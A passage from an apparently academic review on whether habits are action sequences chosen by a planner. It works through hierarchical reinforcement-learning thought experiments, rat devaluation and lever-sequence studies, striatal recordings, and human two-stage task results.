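Suppose the agent can now interrupt a skill when another course is worth more, a rule that Sutton and colleagues proved can only help. If the food becomes worthless when the agent is two steps down the corridor, going on is worth 0. Turning back takes two steps to the junction and four more to the water, so it is worth 0.9⁵ × 8, or 4.72. The agent therefore turns back, and is no longer insensitive to the change in the food's value while inside the corridor.

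The skills and the upper level are the same as before, so passing the local probe does not show that an agent lacks skills. An agent without skills may also fail the probe. A planner that checks the food's worth at every step, for example, may still have good reason to go on, because the food is getting closer and the water further away. At the junction, it should choose water if the food is worth less than 8. After one step toward the food, it should turn back only if the food is worth less than 6.48. This threshold falls to 5.25 after two steps and to 4.25 after three.

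If devaluation reduces the food's value from 10 to 7, this single-level planner will prefer water at the junction and food everywhere in the corridor. It will pass the global probe and fail the local one even though it has no skills. The local probe is informative only if it lowers that value below 4.25 or offers an easier way out, such as the side door.

Weak devaluation can also make a response look insensitive to its outcome. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts the action that used to earn it. The cue's effect remained intact after weak or incomplete devaluation, such as letting the subject eat its fill of one food, but strong and complete devaluation disrupted it substantially. A response that persists after a meal may therefore stop when the outcome becomes bad enough, so a local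 failure is more convincing if the response also persists after the strongest devaluation available.

An agent may also keep going because it replans too slowly to stop in time. Dezfouli and Balleine compare interrupting a habit to a stop-signal task, in which people must cancel a response they are about to make. They usually can if the signal comes soon enough. By analogy, a planner can take back control if it works out the right action before the habit's next action happens. In their earlier simulations, Dezfouli and Balleine assumed that a planned choice takes 400 milliseconds and an action within a sequence takes 100. At those speeds, an agent that learned about the food after its first step would finish the remaining three steps in 300 milliseconds, before its new plan was ready. In a corridor of ten steps, it would stop after about four more. Lengthening the skill can therefore distinguish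 an agent that checks slowly from one that does not check at all.

### Where the outcome falls within the skill

The global probe works in this example because the upper level represents that one skill ends in food. If the food came halfway along a skill that ended at an exit, a stored total for the whole skill would hide the change, and even an upper level that plans would keep choosing the corridor.

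Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, call this a planning mistake and propose that it explains the standard finding with overtrained rats. The rat presses a lever, goes to the food tray, eats, and returns to press again. With enough repetition, they argue, entering the tray and making the next press become one sequence that includes the food. In their account, the planner then evaluates that sequence as a unit, and the error occurs at this choice because making the food unpleasant away from the lever does not change the value the planner uses.

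This difference can be tested without interrupting the agent partway through a skill. The experimenter can devalue an outcome in the middle of a sequence or one at its end, and compare the effects on the choice to start the sequence. A two-level agent of this kind should respond immediately when the final outcome is devalued, but not when the middle one is. A single-level planner searches through every step, so it should respond immediately to both changes. An agent with only cached values should respond to neither until it has new experience.

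The theory also predicts that habits will not form when the action after eating varies. If the rat must sometimes press a left lever and sometimes a right one, entering the tray has no fixed next action to link to. The food therefore stays outside any sequence, and pressing should remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Dezfouli and colleagues note that earlier two-lever experiments found this, but acknowledge that the cached-value account can also explain it, since an animal choosing between two closely matched and changeable options has reason to keep planning.

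When rewards stop in an extinction test, the time that a sequence saves becomes less valuable, so the planner should break the sequence up and return to choosing single actions. Dezfouli and colleagues looked for this in 20 rats that had each earned about 450 deliveries of sucrose solution by pressing a lever. They devalued the sucrose for half the rats by pairing it with a drug that causes illness, then tested all the rats for ten minutes without any sucrose. The two groups pressed about equally in the first five minutes, but the rats with devalued sucrose pressed less in the last five.

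A five-minute test would have classed these rats as habitual. Differences between groups usually shrink during extinction, so one that grows is notable. But each group had only about ten rats, and Dezfouli and colleagues accept that the absence of rewards could instead have restored planning by making the situation feel new or unstable. The result supports their prediction but doesn't show that sequences had broken up.

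It also means experimenters should look for changes during a test. If sensitivity recovers gradually, its average over ten minutes would look like another case of weak planning.

### One drive or several habits

An agent that avoids the food corridor after one devaluation might have learned only about that corridor. A test for a drive must therefore include a second situation.

In an added room, the agent can open a hatch to get the same food or work a tap to get water. Each skill takes two actions, and neither shares any movements with the corridor skills. The food is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the water 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent opens the hatch 86% of the time. After the experimenter makes the food worthless, the agent's probability of choosing the corridor should fall from 81% to 0.3%, and its probability of choosing the hatch from 86% to less than 0.1%. Both changes should appear on its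 next visit to each place, without any new experience there, because both choices depend on the same stored value for the food.

With separate habits, the agent would have to learn each change separately. Suppose it has a cached value for every skill and a learning rate of 0.1. It returns to the junction and finds worthless food at the end of the corridor. After three trips, its cached value for taking the corridor has fallen from 7.29 to 5.31, below the 5.83 of the water skill. The value of opening the hatch is still 9, so the agent keeps opening it until worthless food there lowers that value too.

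A single-level planner can behave exactly like an agent with a shared drive, because it also checks the food's current value in every location. The global test distinguishes a common goal from a set of independent habits, but only the local test can show whether the agent pursues that goal through skills.

The same result could have less interesting causes. An agent that felt ill might do less of everything, so the experimenter should check that it still goes for water in both places. If the smell of food drew the agent to both the corridor and the hatch, making that smell unpleasant would weaken both responses even if the agent made no prediction about where its actions lead. The cues at the two choice points should therefore differ, and the agent should not be able to see or smell the food from either.

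An artificial network may also use one cached estimate in several places that it represents similarly, in which case learning at the junction would spread to the room with the hatch. Devaluing the food somewhere else, without letting the agent perform either skill, prevents this.

### An upper level that does not plan

If the upper level instead uses cached values to choose between the same two corridor skills, the agent fails both probes. When the experimenter devalues the food elsewhere, the stored values remain 7.29 and 5.83, so the agent still chooses the food corridor 81% of the time and then follows it to the end.

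The test has to run in extinction. If outcomes were delivered, this agent too would come to prefer water after three trips to the worthless food, and over a session of fifty trials it would appear to have passed.

Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that, given their evidence for action sequences in people, the upper level might still assign a cached value to a whole sequence without representing which outcome it brings. They propose adding a third choice to their two-choice task and testing whether people select the first two actions, as a unit, according to what those actions lead to. If people do not, the upper level may be using cached values, or all three actions may have become one longer sequence, with the relevant outcome occurring partway through. In the second case, people should make the same third choice whatever the first two have produced.

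The arrangement can also be reversed. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* distinguishes the goal-directed selection of habitual sequences from the habitual selection of goal-directed actions. In the second arrangement, the agent might set out for food at the junction because doing so has been rewarded in the past, then plan its steps. Because the planner takes the goal as given, it would find a way around a blocked passage but would not turn back if the food had become worthless.

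That paper recommends limiting conclusions to what the experimenter manipulated. For the agent at the junction, this means reporting that its choice of skill depends on the food's current value but its steps within the skill do not. Calling the whole agent goal-directed or habitual would hide this difference.

### What five arrangements predict

The table compares five arrangements in the corridor example, assuming that the food has become worthless, that the agent gets no outcomes during the test, and that agents with skills do not interrupt them. In the third column, the agent is already on its way when the experimenter devalues the food. In the fourth, the experimenter devalues the food first and then sets the agent down two steps inside the corridor, so no skill is running.

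| Arrangement | Choice at the junction | Two steps in, already on its way | Set down two steps in | Usual route blocked, food still wanted | Hatch in the other room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned top, reflexive skills | Avoids food | Goes on | Turns back | Copes only if training covered it | Avoids food |
| Cached top, planned execution | Still chooses food | Goes on | Goes on | Finds another way | Still chooses food |
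| Single-level planner | Avoids food | Turns back | Turns back | Finds another way | Avoids food |
| Single-level habit | Still chooses food | Goes on | Goes on | Copes only if training covered it | Still chooses food |
| Step-by-step mixture | Chooses food less often | Sometimes turns back | Sometimes turns back | Sometimes finds another way | Chooses food less often |

No single column is enough to identify the first arrangement, because it behaves like a single-level planner at the junction and in the room with the hatch, but like a single-level habit once it is on its way.

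The third and fourth columns are especially useful together because they differ only in whether a skill is running. The agent is in the same place both times, sees the same walls, and is equally far from the food. A single-level habit that responds to the corridor should continue in both cases, and a single-level planner should turn back in both. Only the first arrangement should continue in one and turn back in the other.

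Dezfouli and Balleine's 2012 model implies that an agent placed in the middle of a learned sequence will show no sign of habit, because it can start the sequence only from the state where it learned to do so. Their later paper contrasts this with the traditional theory of habits, in which a stimulus triggers its response whenever it appears. In the sequence theory, a stimulus only signals when to take the next action, and it does so only after the planner has started the sequence.

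However, being picked up and moved could itself prompt an agent to reconsider. A fair comparison would also interrupt the agent that is already on its way, perhaps by lifting it and putting it back in the same spot. If the agent turned back after this too, the result would show only that handling stops whatever it was doing. A single-level policy with memory could still pass the whole comparison, but only if it had learned to treat the same corridor differently depending on how the agent got there.

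The fifth column separates the second and fourth arrangements, which look identical after devaluation. It covers a change in the agent's surroundings rather than in the food's value. Dezfouli and Balleine describe a classic version in which rats learned to find food by turning right in a T-shaped maze. Experimenters then rotated the maze so that the rats started from the opposite side. After moderate training, rats turned left, toward the place where the food had been. After long training, they still turned right. The rats with long training had stopped using the surroundings to choose the turn, but the test does not show whether they would have turned at all for food they no longer wanted.

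### Pauses, errors and reuse

Response times offer another way, besides devaluation, to look for two levels. If the upper level works only at choice points, deliberation should slow the agent only there. At the speeds Dezfouli and Balleine assumed, the two-level agent takes 400 milliseconds for its first action and 100 for each of the other three. A single-level planner would take 400 for every action, and a single-level habitual agent would take 100. An agent that planned a random 22% of its steps and used habit for the rest would average 166 at every position. In their simulation of a four-button task, the agent combined the buttons first into pairs and then into one sequence, after which only the first press was slow.

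A flat agent could also speed up with practice. In one such model, which Dezfouli and Balleine discuss, the agent stops deliberating once one response is clearly better than the others. That model predicts faster responses even when the buttons light up in random order, because the lit button is always clearly the correct one. If the speed comes from sequences, responses should get much faster only when the order is predictable. People, monkeys and rats do respond faster to predictable sequences, which favours the sequence account over this flat model.

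A pause at the junction could also mean that two exits take longer to assess than one. The side door helps distinguish these explanations too, because an agent that considers its choices wherever it has any should slow down there, while an agent in the middle of a skill should not. Pauses are informative only if the agent can spend more time on some choices than on others. A network that performs the same computation for every action would not pause, even if it had two levels.

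Errors are a second source of evidence, because a skill that starts by mistake should also run to its end. Dezfouli and colleagues cite a monkey that had learned to press a sequence of buttons for a reward and finished the sequence even when the reward came early. They also describe capture errors, in which part of a familiar routine sets off the rest, as when someone means to take off only their shoes but removes their socks too. Dezfouli and Balleine describe another experiment in which the first signals in a random series happened to match the beginning of a learned one, and the animals responded as if the rest of the learned series would follow.

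In the corridor example, the experimenter could devalue the food and then swap the signs at the junction, so that the agent enters the wrong corridor and discovers the mistake one step in. The two-level agent would always go straight on to the food, while the single-level planner would almost never do so. The mixture that plans 22% of its steps would go on in about 45% of trials, and a single-level habit in about 93%. Going on to the food is therefore much stronger evidence against the planner than against the habit. The same agent's avoidance of the food corridor when the signs are correct is the evidence against the habit.

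An error that contradicts the cues along the way is more revealing. If a different button lights up partway through a sequence, an agent running an open-loop chunk should press the old button, while one following a cue-driven habit should press the new one. An agent using a closed-loop skill would also press the new one, so this test can detect chunks but cannot rule out skills in general.

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* puts habits and goal-directed control in conflict in "dual-target" trials, where either a learned sequence or a goal-directed choice can determine the response. The paper suggests that a long run of such trials might reduce the influence of the sequence. If so, the first errors after a change are the best evidence, because repeated conflict may lead an agent to check more often. Dezfouli and colleagues propose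 measuring this directly by counting how often people start a sequence and how often they stop one partway.

An agent with separate skills should also be able to use them for new goals without retraining them. Suppose the experimenter replaces the worthless food with salt worth 12 and shows the agent the change without letting it walk the corridor. The old food skill is now worth 0.9³ × 12 = 8.75, so an upper level that plans should choose it 95% of the time at the next opportunity.

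A single-level planner would also go to the salt at once, so success alone doesn't show that the agent is reusing a skill, but the path it takes can help. During training, the experimenter could place a barrier in the corridor so that the agent learns to walk around it, then remove the barrier in full view before introducing the salt. A planner working out a new route should walk straight ahead, while an agent that reuses an open-loop chunk should still make the detour. An agent using a closed-loop skill might also make the detour if it had come to rely on other landmarks, or it might just as easily walk straight once the barrier was gone. A detour is therefore good evidence of reuse, but a straight path is only weak evidence against it.

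Faster learning about a new goal is weaker evidence. In the four rooms, Sutton and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal either in a hallway or in the middle of a room. Agents with hallway options reached both goals much sooner than agents with only primitive actions, even in their first episode. But better exploration could explain much of that advantage, as it did in Nachum and colleagues' robot tasks. Agents that had only hallway options also did worse than the others in the long run when the goal was in the middle of a room, because they could reach it only by chance while travelling between hallways. Exploration cannot explain why an agent that knows where the salt is immediately takes its old route, including the detour.

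## Experiments on rats trained to perform action sequences

Training rats to press levers in a particular order for food lets an experimenter test single actions and whole sequences in the same animal. In *Evidence of Action Sequence Chunking in Goal-Directed Instrumental Conditioning*, Ostlund, Winterbauer and Balleine (2009) trained rats to press left then right for one food, and right then left for another. They devalued one of the foods in one test, and in another they degraded the contingency by delivering one of the foods for free. In both tests, the rats performed the affected sequence less. Balleine and Dezfouli add that the single presses, counted separately, were insensitive to both changes.

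### What a count of presses can hide

Suppose a rat normally performs each sequence, left-right and right-left, 40 times in a session. After the experimenter devalues the food for left-right, the rat performs that sequence only 10 times but still performs right-left 40 times. It therefore presses each lever 50 times. Someone who compared only the number of presses on each lever would find no difference and might call the presses habits, even though the rat performed the devalued sequence three quarters less often.

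Both sequences contain the same two presses, so a rat that chooses between them by order will press the two levers about equally even if it deliberates before each press. The result is therefore good evidence that rats choose between sequences according to the reward each one earns, but weak evidence that the second press follows the first automatically.

Ostlund and colleagues also tested rats with lesions of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. These rats could still choose between two single actions according to the value of their outcomes. But in the sequence task they mainly withheld the last press of the devalued sequence, as if each press were a separate unit and the food belonged to the press just before it. The task could therefore detect a difference between single presses. Intact rats showed none, which supports the conclusion that they had chunked the two presses.

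Favila, Gurney and Overton (2023), in *The NK1 antagonist L-733,060 facilitates sequence learning*, apply the same reasoning to rats that earn food only when they press two levers in the right order. Devaluation should reduce both presses equally if the rat has chunked the pair, and mainly the press closer to the food if it has not. In their test, the rats ate freely for an hour and then had access to both levers for five minutes in extinction. Because there was no second food as a control, a general loss of appetite could also reduce both presses equally.

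### Pressing the lever and checking for food

Rats also form action sequences on their own. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) studied one seen in almost every lever-pressing experiment, in which the rat presses the lever and then checks the food cup. A press earned a pellet about once a minute, at unpredictable times, so most presses earned nothing. They counted a visit to the cup within 2.5 seconds of a press as an attempt to retrieve food.

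In their first experiment, nine rats were much more likely to visit the cup after a press that set off the pellet dispenser, even if no pellet came out. But they also visited it after a small share of the presses that had no effect. These unprompted visits are the most likely to be the second half of a chunk, because no sound or smell of food could have set them off.

When Halbout and colleagues devalued the food, the rats pressed the lever less but kept trying to retrieve the food. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, devaluation had less effect on presses followed by an attempt to retrieve it than on presses made alone.

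This goes further than the simplest two-level account predicts. In that account, the rat plans whether to start the press-and-visit sequence and then completes it automatically. Suppose a hungry rat presses 100 times and follows 30 of those presses with a visit, and devaluation halves its pressing. Presses with a visit should then fall to about 15 and presses alone from 70 to about 35, so a visit would still follow 30% of presses. If there are instead 25 of each, a visit follows half of all presses, and the rat has become less sensitive to devaluation both in choosing to start the complete sequence and in finishing it.

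Halbout and colleagues attribute the persistent visits to chunking. The visits could also occur because the rat's appetite varies from moment to moment. The few presses it makes after a large meal may come at moments when it still wants the food and so has a good reason to check the cup. Checking also takes little effort, so even a rat with a slight interest in the food might do it.

### When food starts the next action

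Dezfouli and colleagues proposed that in overtrained rats, a chunk may include the food itself. Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment that makes such sequences more plausible. Rats learned to alternate strictly between two actions, the first earning one food and the second earning another. The experimenters stopped rewarding both actions until the rats stopped performing them, then delivered the first food without requiring an action. The rats responded with the second action, which had always followed that food, rather than the first, which had earned it. Devaluing the food did not weaken this effect, so a food can trigger the next action even when the animal no longer wants it.

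In ordinary lever pressing, that next action is another press. Dezfouli and colleagues' 20 overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation late in extinction, which is the main evidence that the resulting sequence can separate into individual presses again.

The rats had first earned sucrose for every press, and then at random intervals averaging 15, 30 and finally 60 seconds. The difference between the devalued group and the controls changed significantly from the first five minutes to the last five (p = 0.026), so the claim rests on a direct comparison of the two periods rather than on a significant result in one and a null result in the other. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

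Dezfouli and colleagues recorded both presses and visits to the tray but analyzed only the presses. If the sequences were breaking up, presses and visits should have become less closely linked as the rats regained their sensitivity to the food's value. Halbout and colleagues' measure, the share of presses followed by a visit, could test this directly. A change in that share just before pressing declined would be much stronger evidence than the decline alone.

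The value of an outcome can still affect an action that food triggers. In another experiment that Balleine and Dezfouli describe, rats learned to use foods as signals for which action to take. Devaluing the food that an action earned made the rats perform that action less vigorously, but the signal still determined which action they chose. This is the reverse of a plan that launches a reflex, because the outcome's value affected the execution of the action rather than its selection.

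Balleine and Dezfouli propose a loop in which a stimulus partly activates a single response or a chunked sequence, and the animal then recalls the outcome and evaluates it. This evaluation either strengthens the response enough for the animal to perform it or blocks it. On this view, the upper level evaluates options that cues have already activated, rather than searching freely among all the animal's skills. Experimenters should therefore check that a cue has not already determined the choice before concluding that a rat planned it.

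### Practice without loss of sensitivity

The theory that habits are chunks predicts that a well-practised sequence will run quickly to its end regardless of what its outcome is worth. Garr and Delamater (2019) tested this prediction in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*. At the start of each trial, two levers entered the chamber and stayed until the rat had pressed twice. Pressing left then right earned a pellet, while the other three combinations earned nothing and led to a five-second wait. Of 64 rats, 28 completed 20 daily sessions, 27 completed 60, and nine failed to learn.

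To measure how repetitive the rats had become, Garr and Delamater used normalised entropy:

U = −[sum over the four combinations of f × log₂ f] / log₂ 4

Here f is the share of trials on which the rat performed a given combination. U is 1 if the rat uses all four equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. A rat that performed left-right on 70% of trials and each of the others on 10% would have a U of about 0.68. By the end, rats trained for 60 sessions had a lower U than those trained for 20, earned more pellets per minute, and varied less in how long they took to start.

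Before each test, the rats ate their fill of either the pellets they had worked for or a different kind. Both groups performed fewer left-right sequences after eating the pellets they had worked for, so even 60 sessions had not made the sequence as a whole habitual. The devaluation worked about equally well in both groups, since each took at least 80% of its food from the kind it had not just eaten when later given a choice between the two.

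Devaluation had a less expected effect on the time taken for each press, and the effect depended on the amount of training. If the upper level decides whether to start and the skill then runs automatically, devaluation should delay the left press but not the right press that follows it. The rats with 20 sessions fitted this prediction. Those with 60 sessions started about as promptly as before but took longer to get from the left lever to the right. Garr and Delamater concluded that goal-directed control had moved from the start of the sequence to its end, and that automatic behaviour need not be habitual.

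The delay in the middle of the sequence is a problem for the two-level account because it appeared in the rats with the most practice. The evidence that control moved is weaker. Garr and Delamater found each delay reliable in only one of the two groups, but they did not directly test whether the size of the delay differed between groups. At the end of training, the two groups also took similar times to complete the sequence, and those times were equally variable. The extra 40 sessions made the rats more accurate but did not shorten the time between the two presses, so it is unclear whether the extra training strengthened the chunk.

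A two-level agent that can interrupt its skills might also slow down between presses. After the left press, the upper level could begin to reconsider and then let the sequence continue, or intervene too late to stop it. The delay would then show that the upper level was monitoring the skill as it ran. Garr and Delamater's data can't distinguish this from a new decision about the second press, but they do show that a skill in rats can depend on the food's value after it has started.

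Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found further evidence that chunking and habit don't always occur together. They trained three groups of rats to press a single lever, then tested whether feeding the rats the food they worked for reduced their pressing. They tested 11 rats after 2 sessions, 11 after 8, and 10 after 16, then gave the last group another 15 sessions and tested it again. Feeding reduced pressing after 16 sessions, but had no detectable effect after 2, 8 or 31.

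The early failures were very unlikely to be habits built by repetition. When Iguchi and colleagues let the rats choose between the trained lever and an unfamiliar one, rats with only 2 sessions showed no reliable preference, while those with 31 sessions pressed the trained lever almost exclusively. The rats with 2 sessions may not yet have learned which lever earned the food.

Iguchi and colleagues also observed that presses on the trained lever came in bursts after both 16 and 31 sessions. If those bursts were chunks, the rats had them when their pressing was most sensitive to the food's value. However, the comparison between 16 and 31 sessions included only seven rats, and presses can cluster in time even if the animal did not select them as a unit. Iguchi and colleagues note that other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after much less training, and suggest that their strain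 of rat may learn slowly.

Other sequences do become habitual. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned a sequence of five different actions and performed it habitually when the task encouraged automatic responding. A routine has more opportunity to develop over five actions than over two, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of actions may not explain the different results.

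### Activity at the start and end of a sequence

If the brain handles a skill as a unit, it should treat the skill's beginning and end differently from its middle. Researchers have looked for this difference mainly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. In rats, damage to its inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, makes actions less sensitive to their outcomes, while damage to its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, can keep even heavily practised actions goal-directed.

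*Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* describes cells that become active when an animal begins or finishes a learned sequence. Jin and Costa, among others, have recorded these start and stop responses, along with cells whose activity stays raised or lowered throughout the sequence. These responses, which researchers have taken as signs of chunking, are more common in the outer striatum. As rats learn to run to the correct arm of a T-shaped maze, similar activity develops there at the start and end of the run. Dezfouli and colleagues cite a report that this pattern weakens when rewards stop, which fits their proposal that sequences break up during extinction.

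Recordings alone cannot show that these signals at the start and end of a sequence launch a skill. The animal also begins to move at the start and expects food at the end, so a single-level agent could have cells that respond at both moments without controlling the behaviour.

In *Dorsomedial Striatal Activity Tracks Completion of Behavioral Sequences in Rats*, Vandaele, Ottenheimer and Janak (2021) trained rats to press a lever at least five times in a row before checking for a reward. Activity in the inner striatum, a region that supports goal-directed action, changed gradually over the sequence, and the researchers could use the activity of a population of cells to work out accurately how far the rat had got. This finding is hard to interpret because the rat might use the information about its progress to decide whether to continue, or only to keep count of its presses.

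Geddes, Li and Jin used light to activate cells in the striatum of mice that had learned a sequence of different actions. Activating one class of cell made the mice more likely to repeat an action, and activating another class made them switch. These cells therefore influence the course of a sequence, but a policy with only one level could also repeat or switch if someone disturbed the part that selects its next action. It would be stronger evidence of a hierarchy if the mice then continued the sequence from the right place, because that would require something to have kept track of the sequence while one of its actions changed.

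Damaging a brain region can show whether action sequences depend on it, though the dependence may be indirect. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* found that rats without a working outer striatum learned their five-action sequence more slowly, while those without a working inner striatum learned it faster. This suggests that the two regions compete during learning and the inner one normally holds back the automatic routine. Lesions in several medial parts of the prefrontal cortex did not affect learning, so the cortex that Ostlund and colleagues damaged may be needed more for choosing between sequences than for learning one.

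Balleine and Dezfouli offer a simpler explanation for why disabling the outer striatum makes practised actions goal-directed again. Without the fast habit, the slower planning system has time to take control. If so, the result would reflect a difference in speed, and it could occur whether or not a higher-level planner normally launches the habit.

Halbout and colleagues separated pressing from checking the cup by temporarily quieting dopamine neurons. They first taught rats that a sound predicted food. When they later played the sound, the rats pressed more and followed a larger share of their presses with a visit to the cup. They then used a drug to quiet dopamine neurons in 18 rats whose neurons carried an artificial receptor for it. The sound no longer increased pressing in these rats, but it still increased the share of presses followed by a visit. In 14 rats without the receptor, the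 drug did not reliably reduce the sound's effect on pressing.

Delivering the drug only to the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower striatum that receives dopamine, also weakened the cue's effect on pressing, though this part of the experiment had just seven rats. Devaluing the food still reduced pressing when the dopamine neurons were quieted. The urge to seek food that a cue produces therefore depends on dopamine in a way that finishing the sequence and weighing the food's value do not. This supports a division between starting and finishing, but the upper level of a two-level agent would have to include at least two influences on starting, the cue and the food's value, because the first can fail while the second still works.

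### Short sequences and assumed boundaries

With a longer skill, an experimenter could compare rats' responses at several positions and see whether sensitivity to the outcome disappears after the start and returns at the end, or fades gradually as the food gets closer. A sequence of two presses cannot distinguish these patterns because it has only one point inside it, between the presses.

These sequences are also too quick for an experimenter to change the food's value midway. Favila and colleagues trained rats until they made both presses within two seconds. In all the devaluation tests above, the rats knew, or could have known, the food's new value before they began. A rat that starts the devalued sequence anyway is unusual, perhaps because it is still a little hungry or has chosen carelessly, and this may affect how it finishes. To test how a rat finishes when it had a good reason to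 start, the experimenter needs a skill that takes long enough to tell the rat about the food's new value partway through, for example with a signal it has already learned to associate with spoiled food.

A rat that learns a sequence in the right order has not necessarily stored it as a chunk. Favila and colleagues built a model that learns only cached values and chooses one press at a time, with one state for the first press and another for the second. It also keeps a fading memory of recent actions, so a reward strengthens both presses. The model reproduced how rats learn a two-press sequence without using an upper level or a stored chunk.

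The experiments also used a narrow range of outcomes. Ostlund and colleagues' rats worked for two foods and Garr and Delamater's for one, and in each experiment the rats worked in a single chamber with the same two levers. A rat that avoids a sequence leading to a devalued food in that chamber shows that it knows what the sequence earns. A test for a drive also requires a second place where the rat must use different skills, and neither experiment included one.

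In most of these experiments, the researcher also decided where the skill began and ended. Garr and Delamater defined it as the two presses, because those earned the pellet. Devaluing the food did not change how long their rats then took to reach the food cup. After long training, it did lengthen the delay between the two presses. The rats might therefore have had a skill that consisted of the right press and the trip to the cup, with a choice point just before it. The hesitation that seemed to contradict the two-level account would then be where the account predicts, although the account would still have to explain why devaluation did not delay the left press.

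Moving the boundary after seeing the results would let the theory fit almost any pattern of delays. An experimenter could avoid this by locating each rat's boundaries before devaluation, using its pauses, its errors when a lever moves, or its striatal activity at the start and end of a sequence. The experimenter could then use the two-level account to predict where that rat would and would not respond to the food's new value.

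## Human choice experiments on whether habits are sequences chosen by a plan

Experimenters can look for chunks in people without devaluing an outcome. If someone has stored two key presses as one unit, the second press should sometimes follow the first even when the screen shown between them calls for a different response. Much of the human evidence comes from the two-stage task, in which people make two choices in a row to win money.

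### The two-stage task

In Dezfouli and Balleine's version, each trial begins with a black square and a choice between a left and a right key. The choice brings up one of two differently coloured slot machines. The person presses left or right again to play the machine, and either wins money or does not.

The left key leads to machine A on 70% of trials and to machine B on the other 30%, while the right key does the reverse. The more frequent result is called a common transition and the other a rare one, and these transition probabilities stay fixed. Each key on each machine pays with probability 0.7 or 0.2, and on every trial there is a one-in-seven chance that the computer redraws these payoff probabilities, so people have to keep working out which machine is currently better.

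Rare transitions separate planned choice from cached choice. Take a person who expects every key on both machines to pay with probability 0.4. They press left, arrive at machine B by a rare transition, and win. With a learning rate of 0.5, their estimate for the key they pressed on machine B rises to 0.7. A planner combines this estimate with the chances of reaching each machine:

planned value of left = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

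planned value of right = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

The planner should now press right, because that key is the better way back to machine B. An agent with cached values records only that it pressed left and then won. If it gives the first press full credit for the win, its value for left rises to 0.7 while its value for right stays at 0.4, so it presses left again.

Over many trials, cached values make a person more likely to repeat the first key after a win, whichever transition came before it. Planning makes the person more likely to repeat the key if the win followed a common transition, and to switch if it followed a rare one.

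Daw and colleagues found both patterns in 2011. They explained the mixture with a single-level account that blends planned and cached values anew before every choice. If so, whether habit governed the first press should not affect how the person makes the second.

Dezfouli and Balleine's 15 participants each completed 270 trials and showed the same mixture. In a regression on the log odds of repeating the first key, where zero means no effect, the coefficient was 0.61 (standard error 0.09) for a win and 0.41 (standard error 0.11) for the interaction between winning and the type of transition.

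### How a stored pair can imitate a cached value

Dezfouli and Balleine argued that planning alone could produce this mixture if the planner can choose pairs of presses as well as single ones. The planner then has six options at the black square: left, right, left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.

Suppose the planner chooses left-right, reaches machine B by a rare transition, and wins. It runs the pair without checking which machine it has reached, so it learns only that left-right led to money. It then values that pair more highly and is more likely to press left on the next trial. Someone who recorded only the first press would attribute this to a cached value. On other trials the planner chooses a single press, waits to see the machine, and shows the usual pattern of planning, so it can produce both patterns without cached values or an arbitrator.

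The two accounts make different predictions about the second press. If a person wins with left-right on machine A, then presses left on the next trial and arrives at machine B, the earlier win gives no information about machine B's keys. A single-level chooser therefore has no reason to favour the right-hand key there, but someone repeating the stored left-right pair will press it.

Dezfouli and Balleine therefore examined the trials on which people reached a different machine from the one on the previous trial. After a win, people who repeated their first key also tended to repeat their second (interaction coefficient 1.02, standard error 0.38). The effect also appeared when common and rare transitions were analysed separately. Neither a win nor a repeated first key had a detectable effect by itself. If people had assumed that a key that paid on one machine would pay on the other, a win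 should have made them repeat the second key whether or not they had repeated the first.

The sequence account does not fully fit the data. When people switched their first key after a win, they repeated the second key less than half the time, although both accounts predict about half. This extra switching enlarges the interaction, so part of the interaction comes from something neither account explains.

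When people repeated their first key, a win had a much larger effect on the second press if the same machine came up again (interaction 3.46, standard error 0.51). The sequence account predicts some difference, because the stored pair and a fresh decision both favour the key that has just won on that machine. But a difference this large suggests that people often looked at the machine before they chose.

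Reaction times gave a second test, because a person who is completing a pair has nothing to decide at the machine and should press sooner. When people repeated the first key after a win but reached a different machine, their second press was faster if it completed the earlier pair than if it departed from it. After a loss there was no reliable difference, so the effort of changing keys cannot explain the effect.

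Dezfouli and Balleine then used an algorithm to sort the second presses by reward, first key and reaction time. People tended to repeat the second key only if they had just won, had repeated the first key, and reacted within 437 milliseconds. The algorithm chose that cut-off from the same data, so it describes these 15 people and does not establish a general speed for habits.

These tests look back only one trial. To account for the whole history of wins and losses, Dezfouli and Balleine fitted eight hierarchical models and eight flat ones to every choice. The comparison gave a probability of 0.99 that the hierarchical family was more common in the population. The best hierarchical model also described 12 of the 15 people better than the best flat one. But the margin was narrow. On a scale from 0 (no better than random guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), the two best models scored 0.30 and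 0.28.

The experiment was sensitive to open-loop chunks in particular. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that if people had used closed-loop skills, which respond to feedback after each action, their second choices would have resembled those the flat account predicts. A person who pursued the money through such skills would therefore have looked like a single-level agent. Dezfouli and Balleine also accept that a cached-value system might operate alongside the stored pairs, and claim only that their data do not require one.

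### Rewards of different sizes

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, agreed that people store action sequences but doubted that sequences explain all the behaviour that seems to come from cached values. They noticed that a stored pair of actions can produce the same behaviour as a cached value only because every win in the original task looks the same. The final screen shows money whichever machine the person played, so a planner can credit the money to the pair without knowing which machine it came from.

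Their solution was to give each key on each machine its own final screen, worth a number of points that drifted between −5 and 5. A planner then has to track the worth of four separate end points, and each one reveals which machine led to it. In their version, common transitions occurred 80% of the time. Imagine that a person runs left-right, reaches machine B by a rare transition, and earns 5 points, while the other end points are worth nothing. The planned values of the two relevant pairs are

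left-right = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1

right-right = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

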